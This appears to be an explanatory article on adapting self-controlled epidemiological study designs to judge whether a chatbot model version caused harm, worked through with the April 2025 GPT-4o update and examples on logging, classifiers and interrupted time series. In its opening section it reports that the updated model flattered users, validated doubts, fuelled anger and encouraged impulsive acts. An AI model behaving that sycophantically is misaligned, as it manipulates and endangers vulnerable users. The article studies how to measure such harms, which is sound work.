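# Attributing harms to AI model versions with self-controlled study designs

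## What it means to blame a model version for a change in incidents

Self-controlled study designs come from epidemiology and compare a person or population with itself at different times instead of with other people. Drug-safety researchers use them to test whether a medicine or vaccine causes a particular harm. The same reasoning can apply to AI systems. Companies replace or adjust the model behind a chatbot several times a year, and reports of harm sometimes rise or fall soon afterwards. The new model may be the cause, or its release may have coincided with heavier use, different users, more press attention or a change elsewhere in the product.

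### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message) to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday 28 April they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints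 about tone* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

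Before release, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on stored prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees that this version was called HH internally, and that A/B testers were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI then rolled back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already conceded that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates.

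OpenAI withdrew HH because of behavior visible in its replies, but the public record does not show whether HH hurt more people than GG did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Their count does not separate the cases by version. HH with its original prompt was in general use for about three days, while the troubling conversations they describe run through the spring and summer. The first puzzling emails from users reached Altman in March, before HH existed. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it is unlikely to have its own count from that time.

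Suppose, though, that someone had kept a daily count of psychiatric crises among ChatGPT users, and the count rose sharply on 25 April. What else would they need to know before blaming HH?

### Incidents, versions and rates

To blame a model version for a change in incidents, researchers first need to define an incident. Here it means a dated event in which harm to a person, property or an institution is linked to the use of an AI system. A hospital admission on 26 April after days of conversation with ChatGPT would count, but a fawning reply would not. The definition uses "linked" rather than the stronger "caused" because the study has to establish causation. Companies often act on signals that fall short of incidents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated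 monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. That may be an excellent reason for a rollback, but a flag marks content and doesn't show whether anyone was harmed.

A version is one fixed configuration of everything that shapes the system's replies: model weights, system prompt, filters, memory, routing and tools. On this definition, the prompt change of 27 April created a new version, although the weights stayed the same. Within a week, many users therefore went from GG to HH, then to HH with a revised prompt, then back to GG. The same version can still produce different replies. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) note that an AI system that carries out statistical analyses can reach different decisions on the same data even when its model, prompts and available tools are held constant, because the language model samples its output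 at random. A version thus sets the chance of a harmful reply, so evidence against it is mainly a difference in rates.

Exposure means use of the suspected version, or the period in which that version served a person. The observation period is the time for which a person's incidents and exposure are both recorded. A rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of time or use in which they could have occurred, for example crises per million user-days. The relative incidence is the rate in exposed time divided by the rate in unexposed time. A value of 2 means that incidents were twice as frequent under the suspected version.

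Raw counts are a poor stand-in for rates. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, list three things that a count in a voluntary incident database mixes together: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. As a formula:

reported incidents = harm per unit of use × amount of use × share of incidents reported

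If use grows by 10 per cent in the week of a release and press coverage doubles the share of incidents that people report, the number of reported incidents rises to 2.2 times its old level with no change in the harm per use. Harm per use can even fall while total harm rises. In a case study of conversational AI and self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives estimates that show this pattern, because use grows much faster than total harm between two periods.

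The choice of denominator matters when a version changes how much people use the product, as the A/B tests suggest HH did. If HH hurt people by keeping them in conversation for longer, a rate of incidents per person would include that effect, but a rate per hour would miss some of it. Dividing by hours measures only how harmful an hour of conversation is.

For a product as large as ChatGPT, chance is a fairly small obstacle to detecting a change in incidents. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If, for illustration, there were one crisis a week per million users, three days would bring about 214 crises, and random variation would typically move that figure by about 15. A version that raised the rate by a fifth would add about 43. A complete count could probably detect that increase but could not show what caused it.

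### Fixed and time-varying confounders

Saying that HH raised the rate of crises means that more crises occurred than would have if the same people had been using GG on the same days. Epidemiologists call this a counterfactual comparison because one of the two situations being compared never happened. Every study has to use something observable in its place. Confounding is the error that results when this substitute differs from the situation it replaces in some way, other than the exposure, that also affects incidents.

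One substitute is to compare users of HH with users of a different model over the same days. But people who choose different models, or use them to different degrees, also differ in other ways related to harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them worse, or people who were already doing badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Comparing light and heavy users does not easily distinguish these explanations.

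The other substitute is the same people at another time. The gain is easy to see if one writes a person's incident rate on a given day as a product:

rate = a × g × θ

Here *a* stands for everything about the person that stays put over the observation period, such as a history of psychosis or a lasting habit of solitude. The factor *g* stands for everything that changes with the date, and θ is the multiplier that belongs to the new version, equal to 1 while the old version is in use. Dividing the person's rate after the release by the same person's rate before it gives

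θ × (g after ÷ g before)

The factor *a* cancels whatever its size, even if no one has measured it or thought of it. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of self-controlled designs in drug safety, describes this control of stable confounders as the main advantage of these designs over comparisons between people.

But *g* remains in the ratio. If the new version multiplies the rate by 1.5 and another change in the same week multiplies it by 1.4, the ratio is 2.1. The ratio would also be 2.1 if the version were harmless and other changes that week multiplied the rate by 2.1. Any factor in *g* is a time-varying confounder, such as hours of use, a wave of news coverage, exam season or a new feature. Bots and colleagues warn that the risk of confounding is especially high when all the exposed time falls after all the unexposed time, or all of it before. A model release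 that reaches every user within two days produces that ordering, unless a later rollback adds unexposed time at the end. OpenAI's notes list several other changes around HH: two new models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April, revised system instructions for GPT-4o on 12 May and another new model, GPT-4.1, on 14 May. A comparison of the month before HH with the month after it would therefore include any effects of these changes. HH itself also combined several changes, which makes inference harder still.

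### Three designs and the questions they answer

An interrupted time series needs no records of individuals. The analyst fits the level and trend of a population's daily or weekly rate before the release date, then looks for a sudden jump or a new slope afterwards. The population serves as its own control, but its membership can change. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew from 500 million in April 2025 to 800 million later that year. If the newcomers were more or less fragile than existing users, fragility would be a time-varying confounder in the series, even though it is fixed in each person.

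The self-controlled case series uses only people who had an incident. For each person, the analyst divides the observation period into exposed and unexposed time, then compares the incident rates in the two. Bots and colleagues frame the question as how likely the outcome is to follow shortly after the exposure, given that the exposure took place at a certain time. Statisticians developed the method to study adverse events after vaccination. In one example from the review, on Guillain–Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) after a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine, the exposed time runs from the fourth to the 42nd day after the injection. For HH, the cases would be people who had a crisis at any time in, say, the spring of 2025, and the exposed time would be the few days on which HH served them.

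A case-crossover study works in the opposite direction, starting from the incident and looking back to see whether exposure was more common just before it than at other times. Bots and colleagues illustrate it with a Hong Kong study of heart attacks and the antibiotic clarithromycin. The investigators checked whether each patient had taken the drug in the 14 days before the heart attack and compared this with up to 100 other 14-day windows for the same patient. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to compare the version a person was using in the two days before a crisis with the version they were using on comparable earlier days.

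Epidemiologists often say that ordinary studies, which compare different people, answer "why me?", while self-controlled studies, which compare the same person at different times, answer "why now?" Suppose a man with a history of mania goes into hospital on Saturday 26 April. His history may fully explain why he had a crisis when others did not, without explaining why it happened that day and not three weeks before, because he had the same history in March. A new version of the chatbot could explain the timing, but so could a lost job or a run of sleepless nights.

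"Why now?" can be a causal question in the full sense. Shahn, Hernán and Robins (2020) worked out what the case-crossover estimate means in counterfactual terms in *A Formal Causal Interpretation of the Case-Crossover Design*. They advise that the design can be useful for testing whether an exposure has any effect at all when there are fixed confounders, but that its estimate of the effect's size calls for extra caution. Bots and colleagues read this work as showing that, under a number of assumptions, the estimate approximates what a hypothetical randomised trial would find. The question is still about relative rates. A study that includes only people who were harmed does not directly show what share of users were harmed, and a threefold increase in a very rare harm may matter less than a 10% rise in a common one.

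### What researchers have applied to AI releases so far

Published studies have applied interrupted time series to AI releases. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, took OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the break point and tracked daily sentiment and topics on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, followed the subjects of 137,154 posts on the main ChatGPT forum over three years and looked for changes of slope at twelve major model releases. They call their method a simplified interrupted time series and say that a fully formal version, which could support causal claims, is beyond the scope of their paper. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025), which does not concern harm, tests 175 features of headline language against the release dates of two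 AI products.

All three use text that people wrote as the outcome, and none counts incidents. A rise in posts about emotional attachment to a chatbot is a reason to look for harm, but it doesn't measure harm as directly as a rate of hospital admissions would.

Searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most AI research first appears, on 6 December 2026 found no studies using the other two designs, meaning no self-controlled case series of a model version and no case-crossover study of chatbot or model use. The case-crossover search did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, so it could have missed a study in a clinical journal. The gap is not very surprising, because public, dated forum posts are enough for a time series, while the other two designs require a record for each person of which version was answering on which day and when the harm occurred.

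## The records needed: versions, incidents and amount of use

All three designs need records of which version was answering, when incidents happened and how much people used the product. The two designs that follow individuals also need these records to be linked for each person, so that a researcher can look up which version a patient was talking to in the week before going into hospital.

### Which version was answering

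A model's public name doesn't reliably identify its version. Outside developers call OpenAI's models through an API (an interface between programs), where the name chat-latest refers to the latest model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed that name at a newer model on 24 June 2026 and again on 7 October. An app that logged only the model name would have identical entries before and after both dates. OpenAI also retires such names. Its *Deprecations* page has a May 2026 notice for two of them, gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest.

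A dated snapshot, which keeps the same weights under a name that includes a date, avoids this problem. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that the later versions of GPT-4o had no public dated snapshot. In late March 2025 OpenAI offered developers the version then running in ChatGPT as chatgpt-4o-latest and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. It removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, and the newest dated snapshot is still from 20 November 2024, five months before HH. Outsiders therefore cannot run HH or GG, and only OpenAI's internal records can show exactly how they differed.

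Much of what makes up a version is outside the model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model's name.

| Change | Dates in force | Use affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for people who kept the default |
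| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour |
| System prompt instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Someone who used Opus 4.6 on default settings from February to late April could have encountered five configurations under one name: the original, medium effort, medium effort with the bug, high effort with the bug, and the length limit. Because the changes reached different users on different dates, together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its own use or evaluations. The harm here was worse code, but a study of injuries would face the same difficulty.

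A usable log would therefore record an identifier for the whole configuration with every reply, and a dated change log would explain each identifier. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and system documentation and give them to incident investigators on request. They note that public databases rarely hold such material because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report that the European Commission's draft form for serious incidents does have fields for software and firmware versions. Those fields suit a device that shows its version number in its settings better than a hosted chatbot that changes without notice.

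### What wrong version labels do to the result

Some version labels will be wrong even in a good log. On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with a different configuration. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, puts the affected share at about 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent at the peak on 31 August. Two more bugs overlapped with it. InfoQ's *Anthropic infrastructure bugs* (2025) quotes the engineers as saying that each bug produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates".

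If the errors have nothing to do with harm, they pull the relative incidence towards 1. Let θ be the true relative incidence, *a* the share of time labelled exposed that was really unexposed, and *b* the share of time labelled unexposed that was really exposed. The study will then find

(θ(1 − a) + a) ÷ (1 − b + bθ)

If the true value is 2 and 0.8 per cent of labels on each side are wrong, the result is 1.98, which is close enough. If 16 per cent on each side are wrong, the result falls to 1.59.

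Version labels can bias a study more when they depend on the person's distress. In September 2025, as Wu recounts, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists this rerouting among its safety measures. Suppose two versions are used for equal amounts of time and are equally harmful, with 100 crises each, and the router moves 40 of the first version's users to the second shortly before their crises. A study that assigns each crisis to the last model that replied will count 60 for the first version and 140 for the second, so the second will look 2.3 times as harmful. Assigning crises to the model the user chose avoids this error but ignores which model wrote the final replies. The log needs to record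 both the chosen model and the answering model for each message.

### Dating and judging incidents

The date of a psychiatric crisis is often uncertain by more than the time a version was in use. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after seven days of cold symptoms, sleeplessness, confusion and bizarre behavior. They had found a chat log of thousands of messages that began three months earlier. A researcher could date her incident to the hospital visit, to the first symptoms a week before, or to some exchange in the preceding months. HH was in general use for about three days, so a week's difference is enough to attribute an incident to a different version. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and notes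 that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Researchers can at least choose a dating rule in advance, such as the first symptom a clinician recorded, and then repeat the analysis with other rules to see whether the result changes.

The date of the report is easier to find than the date of the harm but much less useful. The Commission's form distinguishes an incident's start, end and detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it defines none of them, so "end" might mean the day someone repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. They suggest having reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The filing date of a lawsuit can also be a poor guide to when the harm happened. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes a California court joining several ChatGPT cases into one proceeding, after which the plaintiffs' lawyers said they intended to file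 a number of new ones. If they did, a chart of harm by filing date would show a cluster at that point, regardless of when the injuries occurred.

Assessors must also decide which records count as incidents, preferably without knowing which version was in use. For spring 2025, that would mean hiding dates as well as model names, since anyone who followed the news knows what ChatGPT was like on 26 April. Suppose 100 doubtful cases fall in exposed time and 100 in an equal stretch of unexposed time. If assessors accept 80 per cent of the cases they associate with the notorious version and 60 per cent of the others, the relative incidence would be 1.33 even with no real difference between the versions. Mental health judgments are uncertain enough for expectations to affect them in this way. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies in mental health conversations as desirable or undesirable, they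 agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and that task is simpler than deciding whether a chatbot contributed to an illness.

### How a count can double while the rate stays the same

Even with perfect dates, the number of reports is still the harm per unit of use multiplied by the amount of use (*u*) and by the probability that someone reports an incident (*p*). Changes in *u* and *p* can therefore change the number of reports when harm per unit of use stays the same, as figures for ChatGPT illustrate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that this is about 560,000 people a week, based on roughly 800 million users. This example treats 0.07 per cent as a constant rate of harm only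 for illustration, since signs of an emergency in a conversation do not show that the chatbot harmed anyone. In April 2025, with 500 million weekly users, the same rate would have given 350,000 people. If 1 per cent of cases came to public notice in April and 1.25 per cent in October, the number of reports would have doubled from 3,500 to 7,000 a week.

When a study compares reports before and after a release, the ratio it finds is

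θ × (u after ÷ u before) × (p after ÷ p before)

A log of use supplies the middle term. The last term, the probability *p* that an incident is recorded, is harder to deal with because nobody observes the incidents that go unreported. However, *p* can be low as long as it stays constant. If a hospital always records one chatbot-related crisis in ten, its records will give the right relative incidence on average, though less precisely than a complete record would. If a news story in the week of the release prompts the hospital to record two in ten from then on, a harmless version will appear to double the rate.

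### Press reports compared with mandatory reports

Driverless cars are one of the few cases where a public incident database can be checked against a better record. Companies that test them on California's roads must report each collision to the state within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that relies mostly on press coverage. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions.

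The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant, so a simple delay in press coverage does not explain the mismatch. Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

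The gap arises partly because the database includes events outside California and some that were not collisions. Monthly counts of 0 to 4 are also so small that random variation alone would keep the correlation low. Even so, the comparison suggests that press reports are unreliable for dating a change in harm. A program that searches for breaks in a series found five in the official record and three in the database, and only two coincided.

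The robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Collisions in the official record fell to nearly zero, but the database showed slightly more incidents in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before, a difference well within chance. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to press coverage. A company that rolled back a dangerous chatbot version amid a scandal could likewise see reports rise while harm fell.

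The average delay between a driverless-car incident and its report was 170 days. A few very late reports account for much of that, since the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. Delay matters most when the suspected version is new. If half of all incidents are reported within 17 days, then 17 days after a release the public record contains at most about half of the new version's incidents and nearly all of its predecessor's, so a version that had doubled the incident rate would look no worse than the old one. Abraham and colleagues correct for this by scaling up the incident counts for recent months according to the share of reports still to come, which assumes that delays will follow the same pattern as before.

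Adjusting for miles driven also changed the apparent trend in incidents, though the evidence is weaker than Abraham and colleagues suggest. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the test cars covered 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, and they conclude that growth in driving, not rising danger, explains the number of incidents. But the decline has a p-value of 0.274, so if there were no trend, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep more than a quarter of the time. The mileage also covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere, and a reliable rate needs incidents and mileage from the same people and places.

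Without a usage log, researchers estimate use from proxies. For incidents involving deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but when they adjusted for this proxy and for public attention, the break in the trend came in March 2022. An adjustment that can move the break by a year is far too coarse for attributing harm to a release in a particular week. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the mileage record would be daily messages or hours of use for each version, in each country where someone counts incidents.

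### AI classifiers that detect incidents

AI companies can avoid some of the problems with press reports by searching conversations for signs of harm. To search so many conversations, they use classifiers (models that sort conversations into categories), which also make mistakes. Some harms also leave no trace in a conversation. In one study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

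For rare harms, false positives are the larger problem. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 700 of a million users (0.07 per cent) are in crisis, a classifier that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users produces 560 correct flags and about 1,000 false positives. If a new version then raises the true number of crises by half, total flags rise by only 18 per cent, because the number of false positives barely changes.

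Now suppose the new version is harmless, but the company replaces the classifier on the day of the release, and the replacement wrongly flags two users in every 1,000. Flags rise by 64 per cent. On a chart, this looks the same as a harmful release. A replacement that flags fewer users could also hide a harmful release. OpenAI warns that its measuring tools change and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. To check for this, the company can run the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations from before and after the change. If the old classifier shows no jump at the release date, the new one probably caused the rise.

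Even if the same classifier is used throughout, it can detect incidents differently across versions if it reads whole conversations, because these include the chatbot's replies. A version that mentions psychosis or gives out crisis hotline numbers more readily may make the same distressed user easier to detect. OpenAI also uses the same written guides to teach its models how to respond and to evaluate them, so a better score partly reflects how closely the model has learned the guide.

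Anthropic's research tool, Anthropic Insights, has Claude read a sample of conversations, answer a researcher's questions about each one and group the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the tool tends to overstate harm. Claude can label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and if a question requires it to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so even where there is none. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from questions of that kind. A constant bias would matter less for a before-and-after comparison, but the bias could change whenever a new version of Claude does the reading.

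### Hospital records and the Danish study

Hospital records document harm more directly. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes how researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for signs that chatbots had made their condition worse. The more than ten million notes came from the psychiatric services of a region with 1.4 million residents and ran from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

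They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions got worse in 11 cases, six involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury, and five involved eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company. The 38 cases do not give a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use and nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used one.

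Mentions of harmful use became more frequent over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the increase is probably due to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. Greater awareness would raise *p* in the formula above. Østergaard also thinks that many more cases went undetected. The researchers stress that their study does not establish a causal link.

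These records are poorly suited to finding an effect of the update, even though the study period includes the weeks of GG and HH. The search terms identify a product, not a version, so "ChatGPT" in a note from May 2025 could refer to conversations with any of several versions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, advises clinicians to ask patients which models they use, how often and for what purpose. That would help, but a patient could at best answer "GPT-4o", because HH was an internal OpenAI name. A more practical way to identify the version would be to ask for a timestamped export of the conversations and have the company match the times to its log.

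An incident database can lose the dates of individual cases, as happened with this study. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to turn news stories into incident records. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), dates the incident to February 2026, when news of the study appeared, about eight months after the last patient note. The entry also describes chatbot use as having "directly led" to harm, a causal claim the researchers had declined to make. Anyone counting incidents by month from this source would see one event in February 2026 instead of 38 patients spread over nearly three years.

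### Following one person over time

Hospitals have records of the harm and its date, but the records of model version and hours of use are held by AI companies. A self-controlled study has to link these records for each person, which requires a shared identifier, consent or another legal basis, and logs that still exist when researchers request them.

Keeping logs for only a short time causes problems even when everyone cooperates. Suppose a company deletes its logs after 30 days. If a man falls ill on 26 April and his family connects the illness with the chatbot in July, nobody can establish which version he was using. Deletion also removes the comparison period first, so thirty days after a release that reached everyone at once, the log contains only time exposed to the new version. A company could delete the conversations and keep only the account code, date, version identifier and minutes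 of use, which would cover exposure and amount of use. Checking an old classifier against a new one would still require some stored text. Even the reduced record carries a privacy risk because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

The privacy tools that let outsiders study real conversations rule out this kind of follow-up by design. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each used Anthropic Insights to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups received categories and percentages and never saw the conversations. According to the appendix, each study draws its own random sample from its own time window. One window straddled a model release so that researchers could compare use before and after it across a population, but they could not make the same comparison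 for one person. If a window held 100 million conversations, a sample of 250,000 would have about a one in 160,000 chance of including two particular conversations from the same user, one before the release and one after. Even if it included both, the output has no identifier to link them.

Such samples also contain few cases of rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, 250,000 conversations would contain about 25, and the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic considers the fresh samples a privacy protection because they make it harder to identify someone by combining studies. It says it would revisit its privacy analysis if it ever supported longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time.

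## Interrupted time series: estimating a break at the release date

In an interrupted time series, the analyst extends the earlier trend past the release date and measures how far the later counts depart from it. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) teaches the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. After the ban, hospital admissions for acute coronary events were 11 per cent below the level projected from the earlier trend.

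### The regression

Most such studies use segmented regression, which fits one line before the event and lets the line jump or bend at the event. For counts of incidents, the equation is

log(expected incidents) = log(use) + b₀ + b₁ × week + b₂ × after + b₃ × after × (week − release week) + seasonal terms

Here "week" counts from the start of the series, and "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from the release onwards. The left side is a logarithm, so raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives a multiplier.

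| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| log(use) | Fixes expected incidents in proportion to use | Twice the use, twice the incidents |
| b₀, baseline | Rate per unit of use at week 0 | −0.92 means 0.40 incidents per million users |
| b₁, trend | Weekly growth of the rate before the release | 0.02 means 2 per cent a week |
| b₂, step | Sudden change at the release | 0.18 means a rise of about 20 per cent |
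| b₃, change of slope | Extra weekly growth after the release | 0.01 means about 1 per cent more a week |
| Seasonal terms | Waves that repeat each year, or one term per calendar month | Higher rates every January |

The estimated effect *k* weeks after the release is *e* to the power of (b₂ + b₃ × *k*). Subtracting the release week in the b₃ term is easy to forget, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues leave it out of their printed formula. Without the subtraction, b₂ measures the gap between the two lines at week 0, long before the release.

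### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gets a new version at the start of week 9, and someone has counted incidents for twelve weeks.

| Week | Users (millions) | Incidents | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 102 | 34 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 104 | 36 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 106 | 56 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 108 | 47 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 110 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 112 | 51 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 114 | 53 | 0.46 |
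| 9 (release) | 120 | 58 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 122 | 75 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 124 | 71 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 126 | 66 | 0.52 |

The old version had 366 incidents in 856 million user-weeks, and the new one had 270 in 492 million. Incidents per week rose by 48 per cent, but incidents per user-week rose by 28 per cent, since 270/492 is 1.28 times 366/856. If the counts vary only by chance, following a Poisson distribution (in which the variance equals the mean), the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is √(1/366 + 1/270) = 0.080. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from 1.10 to 1.50, so on this evidence the new version looks harmful.

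But the rate was already climbing. Fitting the trend and the step together gives a rise of 2.3 per cent a week throughout. The average week after the release comes nearly six weeks later than the average week before it, so the trend alone would multiply the rate by about 1.14. The step is what remains: 1.28 ÷ 1.14 = 1.12. Its standard error is much larger, because the trend is itself uncertain:

√(1/366 + 1/270 + (5.83 × 0.0211)²) = 0.147

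In the last term, 5.83 is the number of weeks between the two averages and 0.0211 is the standard error of the weekly trend. That term makes up 70 per cent of the variance.

| Analysis | Ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per week | 1.48 | 1.26 to 1.73 |
| Incidents per user | 1.28 | 1.10 to 1.50 |
| Per user, with trend | 1.12 | 0.84 to 1.50 |
| Per user, with trend and change of slope | 1.13 | 0.84 to 1.52 |

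The same twelve numbers are therefore compatible with a version that cut harm by 16 per cent and with one that raised it by half. Forgetting to subtract the release week in the last analysis would change 1.13 to 1.25.

### How long the series is and how its weeks are related

More weeks of data before the release make the estimate of the trend more precise. With eight weeks of baseline, as in the example, an estimated rise has to exceed 33 per cent before its interval excludes "no change". With 52 weeks at about the same counts, it would only have to exceed 16 per cent. This gain depends on the trend staying straight for the whole year, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against using older data from when the trend was different. A year of ChatGPT data covers many versions, any of which may have changed the trend.

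Splitting weekly counts into daily ones adds little information about the trend, because the series has seven times as many points but covers the same span and contains the same incidents. Neighbouring days also tend to resemble each other, which is called autocorrelation. It arises whenever something that affects incidents, such as a news story, lasts longer than one interval, and it makes a series less informative than its length suggests. In a long series, an autocorrelation of 0.2 multiplies the variance of an average by about (1 + 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.5, and an autocorrelation of 0.6 multiplies it by 4. An analysis that ignores autocorrelation produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

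There are several ways to correct for autocorrelation. The Newey–West method adjusts only the standard errors, while Prais–Winsten regression and ARIMA models include the autocorrelation in the fit. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) does too, with less bias in short series. All of these methods must estimate the autocorrelation from the data. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, tested them on simulated series of 6 to 100 points, with 10,000 datasets for each of 800 scenarios. Every method estimated the step correctly on average, but every method underestimated autocorrelation in short series, and most of the intervals were too narrow. REML did best in longer series. Below 12 points, ordinary regression with no correction had the best coverage, because a bad estimate of the autocorrelation made the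 intervals less accurate than ignoring it did.

The Durbin–Watson test, the usual check for autocorrelation, often fails to detect it. In simulated series of 48 points with a true autocorrelation of 0.2, the test detected autocorrelation in 7 per cent of cases and wrongly indicated there was none in 63 per cent. With fewer than 12 points, it never detected it. The simulations used continuous outcomes, so the exact figures may not apply to small counts, but detection is unlikely to be easier with them.

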